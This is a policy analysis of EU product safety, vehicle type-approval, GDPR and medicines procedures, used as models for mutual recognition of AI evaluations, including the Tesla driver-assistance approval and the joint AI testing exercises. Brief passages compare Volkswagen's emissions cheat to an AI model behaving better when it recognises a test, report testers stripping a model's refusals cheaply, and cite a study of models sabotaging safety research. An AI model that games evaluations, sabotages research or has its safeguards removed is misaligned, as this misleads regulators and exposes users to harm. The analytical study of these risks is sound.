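For most products sold in the EU, from toys to pacemakers, the law sets out what the product must achieve, and the manufacturer shows that it complies, sometimes with the help of an outside assessor. All 27 member states must then allow the product to be sold. No public authority approves the design the way the FAA approves a Boeing. Cars are the main exception, because one country's vehicle authority approves each type and the others accept that approval.

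### The CE mark

A typical product reaches the market in four steps:

1. EU law states essential requirements in general terms. An implant, for example, must not endanger the patient when surgeons use it as intended.
2. European standards bodies write technical standards that turn those requirements into things engineers can measure. If a manufacturer follows a standard the Commission has officially listed, authorities presume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers.
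3. Somebody checks the product. Makers of most low-risk goods do this themselves and keep a file of evidence. Makers of riskier goods must hire a notified body, a private or public assessor designated by one member state.
4. The manufacturer signs a declaration that the product complies and puts the CE mark on it. Other member states can't then demand their own approval before it goes on sale.

A manufacturer can choose a notified body in any member state, wherever its factory is. The country that designated the notified body supervises its work but might never examine the product. Companies pay the notified bodies that assess them, and a company that finds one too strict can try another next time. For goods that need no notified body, the CE mark is based only on the manufacturer's own declaration that the product meets EU requirements.

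### Stopping a product already on the market

A country that finds a dangerous product can restrict it under what EU law calls a safeguard procedure. Articles 51 to 53 of the EU's vehicle regulation, in the consolidated text published by EUR-Lex (2024), show how it works:

1. A national authority with good reason to suspect a serious risk or a breach of the rules evaluates the vehicle.
2. If the evaluation confirms the problem, the authority orders the company to fix it.
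3. If the company doesn't, or the danger is urgent, the authority can restrict sales, ban them or recall vehicles within its own country.
4. It notifies the Commission and the other member states, with its evidence and the company's arguments, and informs the authority that approved the vehicle.
5. The other states and the Commission have one month to object.

If nobody objects to a country's restriction, the law treats it as justified, and every other member state must take similar measures. A single small country can therefore get a car taken off the whole EU market. If somebody objects, the Commission consults the countries and the company, then decides for all member states whether the restriction is justified. If it isn't, the country that imposed it must withdraw or change it.

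Other product laws follow the same pattern with different deadlines. The Cyber Resilience Act has a safeguard article for digital products, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 52 - 60)*, and the AI Act has one for AI systems.

| Law | Time to object | Time for the Commission to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle regulation | One month | No fixed limit |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Three months | Nine months from the first notice |
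| AI Act | Three months, or 30 days for a banned practice | Six months from the first notice, or 60 days for a banned practice |

This arrangement suits a country like C, which would benefit from B's findings. But someone in at least one country still has to check products after they go on sale. Six or nine months is also a long time for a dispute about an AI system.

### Breast implants with the wrong silicone

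The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to assess how it made breast implants. In 2010 French inspectors found that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its files. By common estimates, about 300,000 women in some 65 countries had received PIP implants.

TÜV Rheinland had visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, each time with advance notice. It hadn't examined the implants or PIP's business records. A German patient sued, arguing that invoices and delivery notes would have shown that PIP was using the wrong gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law hadn't generally required a notified body to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. A notified body had to do more only if it had evidence that the devices might not comply.

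The assessor may therefore have done roughly what the law required, yet the fraud went on for years. Every country that allowed the implants on its market relied on the same announced visits.

The EU adopted new medical device rules in 2017, and they took effect in 2021. Notified bodies must now make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every five years and test samples. Experts from the Commission and other member states help assess a notified body before its own country designates it, and an expert panel reviews the notified body's clinical evaluation for some of the riskiest implants. Notified bodies did not have enough capacity for the stricter checks, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of older devices until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates.

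### Diesel cars that recognized the test

In September 2015, after American regulators accused Volkswagen of cheating, the company admitted that about 11 million diesel cars worldwide, including about 8.5 million in Europe, contained software that could recognize an emissions test. The software reduced pollution during the test and let it rise on the road. An AI model that behaved better whenever it recognized an evaluation would similarly mislead its home authority and every host country that relied on the result.

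European countries that hadn't approved the cars could do little about them. Under the old rules, only the authority that had granted an approval could withdraw it. Other countries could refuse to register new cars for up to six months if they found a serious danger, but otherwise they had to take their complaint to the approving authority. In 2016, German tests suggested that some Fiat models turned down their emissions controls after about 22 minutes, when the official test lasted about 20. Italy, which had approved the cars, disagreed, and Germany had to ask the Commission to mediate.

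The reform that followed applied from September 2020. According to the summary in the European Parliament's *Approval and market surveillance of motor vehicles and their trailers* (2018), each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered the year before, with a minimum of five. A country that registers two million vehicles a year must therefore do 50 tests, including at least ten for emissions. The Commission can run its own tests, using a different laboratory from the one that did the original tests, and can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per faulty vehicle. The maximum fine for 8.5 million cars would be €255 billion, more than Volkswagen's revenue in 2015.

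Under Article 54 of the new regulation, a host authority that finds another country's approval doesn't comply with the rules must now refuse to recognize it. The approving authority has a month to respond. If it agrees with the refusal, it withdraws the approval everywhere. If it objects, the Commission decides whether the refusal was justified.

Some of the old incentives remain, because the approving authority still collects fees from manufacturers, and they can choose where to apply. The reform introduced peer reviews of national authorities, but an authority is exempt if all its testing laboratories are accredited under international standards. Fifty tests a year in a large country may eventually reveal a widespread fraud, but probably not a fault that appears only in unusual conditions.

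### Tesla takes its software to the Netherlands

On April 10, 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved software that does much of the driving in a Tesla while the driver watches the road. Tesla called it Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised and has since renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep them ready to take over, and they remain responsible.

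Tesla's home country is the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks afterward, so there is no American approval for Europe to accept. RDW, the Dutch authority, also points out that the European software differs from the American version, so results from one don't apply directly to the other. RDW is thus a lead authority that Tesla chose, rather than its home regulator. A similar arrangement for AI wouldn't have to wait for the US government to start issuing certificates.

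The system didn't fit existing EU rules. Traficom (2026), Finland's transport agency, explained that the system could match the speed of surrounding traffic when the posted limit was uncertain, and that it let the driver take both hands off the wheel on more kinds of road than the rules allowed. Rules written for separate functions also didn't fully apply to a single deep-learning system that performs them all together. Regulators of general-purpose AI would face the same difficulty on a larger scale.

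Article 39 of the vehicle law, *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), allows approval of technology like this. The manufacturer must explain why the existing rules don't fit and present test results showing that the product is at least as safe as those rules require. A national authority can then grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, and must send the supporting file to the Commission and the other member states.

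Each of the other member states can accept the provisional approval by writing to the authority that granted it, or wait for a committee of all the member states to vote on EU-wide authorization. A vote in favor requires at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. If the Commission authorizes the approval, it can attach restrictions, such as a limit on the number of vehicles, and must start updating the rules to cover the new technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which other manufacturers can use the technology too. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later, including in the countries that accepted it.

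### The Dutch evidence

RDW studied the system for more than 18 months. According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, its staff spent over 3,000 hours on more than 1,000 test runs, on test tracks, on public roads and in extreme weather. They also compared data from 1.8 million kilometers driven by Tesla's test vehicles in Europe with data from recent Teslas without the system. RDW's experts checked how Tesla had collected and analyzed the data.

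The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, questioned that evidence within a week. Its *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) pointed out that the system seemed to go beyond even the forthcoming version of the UN rules for driver assistance. In June, Reuters reported that Tesla had given Dutch and Swedish regulators safety statistics that independent researchers considered misleading. The Dutch infrastructure minister refused to pause or reopen the approval (Gore-Langton, *Minister won’t review Tesla self-driving cars despite concerns*, 2026).

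RDW replied that it hadn't relied on the manufacturer's information alone. This answers part of the criticism, because 1,000 test runs are a serious investigation. But RDW said commercial confidentiality sometimes prevented it from publishing the substance, so outsiders can't check how much weight it gave to Tesla's figures.

By June nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometers without what RDW called "any relevant incidents". That distance is too short to reveal much about deadly faults. The Netherlands has roughly one road death for every 200 million kilometers driven, so ordinary cars would probably have gone that far without a death too. But RDW made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly, which should help RDW notice problems as the distance grows.

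### Who accepted, who waited and why

A host country can review another country's approval carefully without repeating the tests, as Finland did with the Dutch approval. Traficom went through the file with RDW and Tesla and asked about Finnish conditions, such as whether a driver could grab a moving steering wheel quickly enough on ice, and whether the system would overtake safely on a winding two-way road where hills block the view. Traficom also worried about a setting that let drivers allow speeds up to 50% above the limit, since speeding is already very common in Finland.

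Traficom could take its time. Only about 6,500 Finnish cars, or 0.24% of the country's passenger cars, could use the system, and Traficom mentioned this when it discussed how urgent the decision was. Far more people would be waiting for a host country's decision on a popular AI model.

The speed setting became the main dispute across Europe. Sweden, France and Croatia questioned it, and Norway raised concerns, according to EVwire's *Finland may approve Tesla FSD Supervised before EU vote*. In October, Germany's transport minister backed fast EU-wide approval and Tesla offered to change the name, according to Stan (2026), *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*. Germany's support depended on the new name and a speed margin of no more than 10%. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population, so they would have needed only a few allies to block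 the vote.

Tesla gave way, and on November 3 RDW approved an update that cut the speed margin from 50% to 10%, according to *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026). The setting also returns to zero each time the car starts. Finland accepted the Dutch approval on November 10 (EconoTimes, *Finland Recognizes Dutch Provisional Approval for Tesla Driver-Assistance System*, 2026).

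| Country | Concern or condition | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | Retaking the wheel, overtaking on winding roads, speeding | Accepted the Dutch approval |
| Croatia | The speed margin | Accepted it |
| Italy | None reported | Accepted it |
| Germany | A new name and a 10% speed margin | Hadn't accepted it nationally, but promised its vote |
| France | Speed and driver monitoring | Refused the system in July, but promised its vote |

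France announced its change of position on December 4. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France had asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads and quick attention to feedback from drivers there. Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* counts twelve countries that had allowed the system by then, but most were small, and the vote needs large countries to pass.

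Politics also played a part. Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, said he supported EU-wide approval after talking to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive. The Commission postponed the committee's discussion until December 15, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). Jakobi reports that everyone involved still thought the system needed technical changes before EU-wide approval, and that the Netherlands had submitted a revised list of these changes on November 10.

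The host countries probably got more out of Tesla than they would have with only a right to comment. RDW had approved the 50% margin, and the reasons for it were still under discussion in June. Tesla changed its position because it needed German and French votes. Under a passport, the system would have been available in all 27 countries in April, and those governments would have had much less bargaining power. However, drivers in the countries that accepted the approval early could use the looser setting for months.

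### When the software changes

The authority that granted an approval also decides what happens when the manufacturer changes the product. Under Articles 33 and 34 of the vehicle regulation, the manufacturer must report any change to the details recorded in its approval file. The authority then has three options:

- It issues a revision, which updates the file, if the vehicle still complies and no test needs repeating.
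- It issues an extension, with an updated certificate, if the change needs more tests or alters the certificate itself.
- It requires a new approval if an extension can't cover the change.

Other countries have no vote on which option the approving authority picks. RDW treated the November update as too minor to require amending the approval, according to 凤凰网's Chinese report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). The authority had concluded that the update wouldn't make the system drive worse or have unexpected effects, and it informed the nine other EU countries that had accepted the approval by then. Tesla sent the update to cars over the internet.

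Finland relied on the same authority for cars already on the road. Traficom decided that most of these cars wouldn't need a Finnish inspection when they received the system, because the approving authority had already followed international rules on software updates to assess the car with the software installed.

That was reasonable for an update that mostly made the system more cautious. The risk would be greater with an update that improved driving in Dutch cities but made the car worse at overtaking on Finnish roads. If RDW judged the change to be minor, Finland might only receive a notice. Finland could still use the safeguard procedure, but it would first have to discover the problem and evaluate the car. A host that accepts an approval is therefore also trusting the lead authority's judgment about future updates.

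### What the AI Act borrows

The AI Act uses the CE mark for what it calls high-risk AI systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices, and these systems go through the product's usual procedure. The second is AI for listed uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam grading. Developers assess most of these systems themselves. The main exception is biometric identification and similar systems, which a notified body must assess if the developer hasn't fully applied the relevant standards.

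The CE mark covers an AI system but not the general-purpose model it is built on, which the AI Office supervises under separate rules. A company that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model has to show that the tool complies, using technical information that the Act requires the model's developer to provide. A member state can use the safeguard procedure against the tool but not against the model.

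Assessors outside the EU could eventually take part. Article 39 of the AI Act lets a body in a non-EU country do a notified body's work if the EU has an agreement with that country and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. The Act's introductory text (Recital 127) encourages the Commission to pursue such agreements. The EU has older agreements on product testing with countries including the United States, Japan and Canada, but none is known to cover the AI Act.

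Even with an agreement, an American assessor would check systems against EU requirements. Article 39 would mainly save an American company from hiring an assessor in Europe, and only for the minority of high-risk systems that need one. It wouldn't make American test results count as proof that a system meets EU law, or let CAISI's evaluations of frontier models replace the AI Office's.

Foreign assessors also have little to do yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

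## What can a host country do when it disagrees?

The safeguard procedure in EU product law mostly helps a country once a product is already on sale. EU data protection and medicines law let other countries object earlier, while one country's decision is still a draft. If the countries can't agree, a higher body settles the dispute for all of them. A country without such rights can still block a service on its own territory, as several governments have done with AI chatbots.

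### Objecting to a draft

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives a company that operates in many countries one lead authority, in the country of its main European base. Meta's lead authority is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. A lead authority decides whether a company broke the law, not whether it may launch a product, but its relationship with other countries' regulators is similar to the one a lead AI evaluator would have.

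The procedure comes from Articles 60 and 65 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016):

1. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
2. They have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection", which must explain what is wrong with the draft and why the error puts people's rights at risk.
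3. The lead authority either revises the draft or refers the dispute to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where all the national authorities sit.
4. The Board votes, normally by a two-thirds majority, and the lead authority must base its final decision on the result.

According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2020* (2022), authorities often agree early and never reach the last step. Three Irish cases against Meta's companies did reach it:

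| Case | Authorities that objected | Fine Ireland proposed | Final fine | Time from start to final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp, 2021 | 8 | €30–50 million | €225 million | About 2 years 9 months |
| Facebook and Instagram, announced January 2023 | 10 | At most €59 million | €390 million | About 4 years 7 months |
| Facebook data transfers, May 2023 | 4 | None | €1.2 billion | About 2 years 9 months |

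Ireland proposed at most €109 million across the three cases and ended up imposing €1.8 billion, almost 17 times as much.

The WhatsApp case was about whether the company had properly told people what it did with their data. Hunton's *Irish Commissioner Fines WhatsApp €225 Million for GDPR Violations* gives the range Ireland originally proposed for the fine. The Board told Ireland to reassess and increase the fine, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd*.

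In the Facebook and Instagram cases, Hill and Hunt (2023) counted ten objecting authorities. The Board thought the proposed fines, at most €36 million and €23 million, were too low to be effective or dissuasive, and Ireland raised them to €210 million and €180 million (EDPB's *Facebook and Instagram decisions*). The Board also overruled Ireland's view that Meta could legally treat personalized advertising as part of its contract with users (Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*). For an AI model, this would be like changing the home country's evaluation result from a pass to a fail.

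The third case concerned Facebook's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States. Ireland proposed to suspend the transfers, and all 47 of the other authorities agreed. Only four, from Germany, France, Spain and Austria, also wanted a fine. Ireland considered a fine disproportionate, and informal talks didn't change its position. After the Board sided with the four, Ireland imposed the largest fine under the law up to that point, according to the amounts in the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning data transfers from the EU/EEA to the US*. Two of the four also asked for, and got, action on data already transferred.

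Objectors have less control than these results suggest, because the Board rules only on the points they raise (EDPB's *1.2 billion euro fine for Facebook* (2023)). If every authority overlooks a problem in the draft, the Board won't fix it. When the Board went further and directed Ireland to open a wide-ranging new investigation of Meta, Ireland called the direction possible "overreach" (The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission increases Meta fines to €390m after European ruling* (2023)) and took the Board to court, but lost in January 2025.

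### Where the time went

Most of the time in the WhatsApp case passed before arbitration began. Ireland opened its inquiry on December 10, 2018 and circulated a draft two years later, on December 24, 2020. It then spent five months trying to settle the objections before referring them to the Board on June 3, 2021. The Board decided in eight weeks, and Ireland announced the fine on September 2.

The court case has taken much longer. WhatsApp challenged the Board's decision, and a lower EU court dismissed the challenge in 2022 without examining whether the Board was right. In February 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that companies can challenge such decisions directly and sent the case back (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P*, 2026). By then, more than seven years after the inquiry opened, no court had ruled on whether the Board was right. An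 AI developer would probably want the same right to sue, but the disputed model would be out of use long before the judgment.

The EU has tried to speed things up. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets new deadlines, which apply to investigations that start after April 2, 2027:

- The lead authority must circulate a summary of the key issues within three months. The others have four weeks to comment, and it must respond to their comments.
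- If they disagree about the scope of an investigation that began with a complaint, the Board settles that question immediately.
- The lead authority must produce a draft decision within 15 months. It can extend this once, by up to 12 months, in a complex case.
- If other authorities object to the draft, it has three months to revise it or go to the Board.

The deadlines are generous. The two years Ireland spent on the WhatsApp draft would have fit within the extended limit, and a complex case that goes to the Board could still take about three years. Missing a deadline doesn't invalidate anything. The main penalty is that a host authority can take provisional measures at home without having to prove urgency, if it has warned that people need protection and the lead authority still misses the extended deadline.

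If nobody comments on the scope of an investigation at the summary stage, authorities generally can't object to it later. A well-staffed regulator can spot gaps in the scope that early, but a country like C might not notice them until it sees the draft.

Norway has already used the existing emergency power successfully. After the January 2023 decisions, Meta changed its legal justification for personalized advertising but kept showing the ads. In July, Norway's regulator banned the practice in Norway for three months, and in August it began fining Meta a million kroner a day. Norway asked the Board to make the ban permanent across the whole European Economic Area, and the Board then told Ireland to extend it there. Norway could do this even though it has fewer than six million people and isn't in the EU.

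### One country assesses a medicine

EU medicines law makes it harder to object. A company that wants to sell a medicine in several countries can ask one of them, the reference member state, to assess it. (Some medicines, including new cancer drugs, must go through a central EU procedure instead.) The other countries have 90 days to accept the assessment and can refuse only if they see a "potential serious risk to public health".

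The European Commission's *Guideline on the definition of a potential serious risk to public health* (2006) limits a host country's objections to exceptional cases. Roughly, it requires a significant probability that a serious hazard from the proposed use of the medicine would affect public health. The EMA, the EU's medicines agency, accepts disagreements about a medicine's safety, quality or effectiveness, or about the product information. Regulators still argue about what counts as serious.

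If a country objects to the original assessment of a medicine, a coordination group of national regulators has 60 days to reach an agreement, according to the EMA's *Coordination Group for Mutual Recognition and Decentralised Procedures*. If it can't, the EMA's scientific committee reviews the dispute and the European Commission makes a decision that binds every member state. Countries that accepted the original assessment can authorize the medicine at the company's request while the dispute continues.

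Objections rarely get this far. Between 2006 and 2013, regulators completed 10,392 of these procedures, and 377 of them, or 3.6%, went to the coordination group. The rate fell from 14.5% in 2006 to 1.6% in 2013. The group settled 272 of the disputes and passed 105 on to the EMA. Most medicines that faced a formal objection still went ahead. Regulators refused the medicine or the company withdrew its application in 70 of the 377 cases.

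These rules would treat B and C differently in the AI example. B's finding about the filters could plausibly meet a "serious risk" test. C's question about elections probably wouldn't, unless the countries defined risk more broadly than medicines regulators do. Allowing objections only on narrow grounds keeps trivial ones from delaying everyone, but someone has to decide in advance which harms count.

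### Is a right to comment enough?

The data transfers case is close to a test of what comments achieve without arbitration. Ireland heard the four objectors' arguments, discussed them informally and still wanted no fine, so it would have imposed none if it had been free to decide.

Medicines regulators settled 72% of the disputes among themselves, which looks more encouraging, but they knew that the EMA and the Commission would step in if they failed, and a country defending a weak assessment had good reason to compromise. Cyprus's financial regulator had less to fear from other countries' requests and often answered them late.

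Without an arbitrator, a comment helps mainly when it gives the home authority new information, as B's would. It helps much less when the home authority already has the facts but disagrees about how serious they are, as Ireland did. A country negotiating a notice-and-comment agreement for AI should therefore worry more about who decides if the home authority rejects its comment than about how long the comment period is.

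The Irish cases have limits as evidence. They overstate how much a typical draft changes, because only serious disputes reach the Board. Ireland might also have written different drafts if nobody could have overruled it. And raising a fine for past conduct differs from stopping a dangerous model before release, when a mistaken objection would delay a useful product.

### Blocking a chatbot

Host countries have already acted alone against AI services, usually under general laws on privacy or online content.

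| Order | Legal ground | How long it lasted | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy against ChatGPT, March 2023 | Privacy law: no valid basis for using personal data in training, poor information for users, inaccurate answers about people, no age checks | About four weeks | Added privacy notices, an age check, and ways to object to the use of data for training |
| Italy against DeepSeek, January 2025 | Privacy law: inadequate answers about what data the company collected and where it stored them | No end date announced | No privacy changes announced in response |
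| Indonesia against Grok, January 2026 | Rules that make online services keep out prohibited content, including sexual deepfakes | 22 days | Restricted image editing and promised further safeguards |
| Malaysia against Grok, January 2026 | Communications law on obscene and offensive content | 12 days | The same restrictions |

Italy's order against ChatGPT restricted OpenAI's use of Italians' personal data, and OpenAI responded by closing the service to people in Italy. The regulator then listed the changes it required, and the service returned on April 28, 2023. Italy could move this quickly because OpenAI had no European base at the time and so had no lead authority. Since OpenAI set up its European business in Ireland in 2024, Italy has normally had to work through the Irish regulator or show that a case is urgent. A company that opens a European office therefore reduces the number of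 governments that can easily act against it under privacy law.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, was less cooperative. When Italy's data regulator asked about its data practices, it replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that EU law didn't apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data two days after making the questions public. DeepSeek's app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. Italy's competition authority had more success in a separate case, and by early 2026 DeepSeek had agreed to give users clearer warnings that its chatbot can make things up.

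People used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexual images of real women and children. Malaysia's regulator sent two notices and decided the replies relied too much on users reporting abuse. Indonesia blocked Grok on January 10, and Malaysia followed a day later. Within the week, Musk's social network X, where much of the abuse was happening, said Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Malaysia restored access on January 23 and Indonesia on February 1, on condition that the company kept its promises.

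The two blocks probably contributed to this, but they weren't the only pressure on X. British and Californian authorities opened investigations in the same week, and the EU had ordered X to keep documents about Grok. The blocks also let the two governments make restoring the service in their own countries depend on specific safeguards.

### Why blocks are limited

A block works only on what the company still controls. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model ten days before Italy's order, under a licence that let anyone use them. The order stopped Italians from getting the official app and protected their data from DeepSeek, but they could still run the model themselves or use it through another company.

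People can also get around a block on a hosted service by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied more than 8,000 software developers during Italy's ChatGPT ban. Italian developers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while Italians' use of tools for evading censorship increased. Blocks can still reduce casual use, such as teenagers making deepfakes of classmates, but they are much less likely to stop a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack.

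A company may also not care about losing a small market. Indonesia has about 280 million people, so a company blocked there loses a large potential audience. A country of two million would probably have to join others to get the same attention. The EU's members do this through the Commission, and Indonesia and Malaysia did something similar informally by acting within a day of each other.

Trade law also requires a government to have acceptable reasons for a ban. The World Trade Organization's services agreement applies to services sold over the internet, and a ban can break a country's promise to open a particular market. The agreement allows exceptions to protect public morals, health or privacy, among other things, but the government must show that its measure is necessary and doesn't discriminate unfairly between countries.

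In the best-known case, Antigua and Barbuda complained that American laws kept its betting websites out of the US market. In 2005 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the laws protected public morals, but found that the United States hadn't shown it applied them equally to domestic and foreign companies taking remote bets on horse races. A country that blocked a foreign chatbot for making sexual deepfakes while ignoring a local one that did the same would have a similar problem. Privacy and obscenity, the grounds in the four orders above, fit the exceptions fairly well. Blocking a model because the home authority's tests were poor would be harder to defend unless the host could connect the poor testing to a specific harm.

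In practice, WTO rules are a weaker constraint than they sound. Antigua won the right to retaliate against American intellectual property, up to $21 million a year, but the United States kept its restrictions. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges. A host country has more reason to worry about direct pressure, like the tariff threat that preceded Canada's approval of the Gulfstream jets.

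### When the United States is the host

The United States is a host country too, because American companies use many Chinese open-weight models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a report on these models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). It compares them to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American phone networks bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace such equipment.

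The committees examined three companies. Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, which handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operations. Anysphere built the main model in its coding tool, Cursor, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the Moonshot model (IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026)).

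The chairmen had no Chinese safety approval to rely on, because China doesn't require a company to register weights it publishes only for users abroad. Home approval of a model's safeguards wouldn't mean much anyway. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report describes how testers cut the refusal rate of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, for an estimated $4,400. The report also cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, which an ordinary coding test could easily miss.

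The chairmen recommended steps the United States can take by itself, rather than asking Beijing for better tests. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of their 12 proposals. The government would test Chinese models systematically, require an "AI bill of materials" showing which models a product contains, and keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. It would also support American open-weight models as replacements. Restricting what the government buys is easier than banning a model, since the government is the customer and trade rules on services mostly don't cover its own purchases.

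The Huawei comparison is only partly convincing. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. The committees also acknowledged that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. They make a stronger case for tracing the models, because a company can't replace a model that it doesn't know is in its software. The proposed bill of materials would help companies identify those models, which would be useful even if every Chinese model were harmless.

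In the summer, the committees asked DoorDash for documents. *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who called the request politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

### Losing access

A host that objects may lose access to the model. In July 2024 Meta said it wouldn't release in the EU its next models that handle both images and text, because it found the rules there too unpredictable. When those models came out that autumn, their licence excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. The EU hadn't blocked the models, and its market is much larger than that of most countries that might want to object to one.

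Governments can also threaten to restrict access to technology. In August 2025 President Trump said countries with digital taxes or rules he considered unfair to American technology companies could face tariffs and limits on their access to American chips. Britain lost early access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 in 2026 without having raised any objection, so a country that objects has little reason to assume it will keep its access.

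Chinese models carry a different version of this risk. According to the House report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects the most powerful ones to stop being freely downloadable. A country that already has the weights could keep using them but would not get later versions. If it relied on an American model that runs on the developer's servers, it could also lose the current version, possibly overnight.

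These risks may keep a host country from objecting during a comment period. If C depends on A's models for its hospitals and schools, it may decide that complaining about the filters isn't worth the trouble. A's authority, having received no objection, might then wrongly conclude that C was satisfied.

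## Can test results from one country be trusted in another?

Before country B can object to country A's certificate, B's institute has to decide whether to believe the test results behind it. The best evidence comes from government institutes that tested the same models together and compared their findings. They belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

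### The joint exercises

The network's second exercise tested whether chatbots' safeguards held up in ten languages (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026). The third covered agents (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). The network released the results of the third on July 17, 2025 (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network*, 2025).

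| | Second exercise | Third exercise: fraud and data leaks | Third exercise: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Britain, the EU's AI Office and Australia |
| Models | Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | One large closed model and one smaller open-weight model | Two open models, called E and F |
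| Languages | Ten | Nine | Not compared |
| Tasks | 699 prompts in the full English set | 156 per language | 119 hacking puzzles |

The published lists of participants in both exercises include every member except the United States, although the hacking tests used the US institute's version of one benchmark. The exercises are therefore mainly evidence about how results vary among host countries. Mistral Large and Gemma 2 are far behind today's frontier models, so their exact scores matter less than how much the scores varied.

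### Same model, different score

One country's test report is useful to another only if it covers the model that the second country's residents will use, and a matching name doesn't guarantee that. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research, and one of the four was a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. Testing before release leaves time to fix problems, but someone then has to confirm that the released version behaves the same way.

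The same weights can also perform differently depending on who runs them. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) warns that companies hosting the same model may limit how much text it can take in or store its weights less precisely to save computing power. Bugs in the hosting software can weaken a model too. A tester who unknowingly used a weakened copy could report that a dangerous model was fairly harmless.

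The hacking tests in the third exercise give an idea of how much the testers' choices matter:

| What the testers changed | What happened to the score |
|---|---|
| The benchmark, from Intercode to the harder Cybench | Model E fell from about 68% to about 11% |
| Temperature, a setting for how random the answers are, from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's Intercode score fell by about 39%, while Model F's changed little |
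| The instructions, by adding step-by-step reasoning and an example | Model F's Intercode score fell from about 57% to 51%, but prompts had no statistically significant effect overall |
| The limit on text per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (pieces of words) | Almost no change |

B can't correct for these differences with a standard adjustment. Temperature hurt Model E's results but hardly affected Model F's. South Korea's institute found no significant effect when it varied the temperature in the fraud and leak tests.

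Testers also differ in how hard they try to draw out a model's abilities, a process called elicitation. On Cybench, both models had solved only about 5% of tasks by 150,000 tokens. A tester who stopped Model E there would have reported roughly half its eventual score. Neither model gained much after about a million tokens, though more capable models might keep improving beyond that.

Results also depend on the number of attempts. Given ten tries at each Intercode task, Model F had a mix of successes and failures on 57% of the tasks, and Model E on 49%. B therefore needs to know whether A counted a task as solved when the model succeeded once, usually or every time. For hacking, one success may be enough, because an attacker can keep trying.

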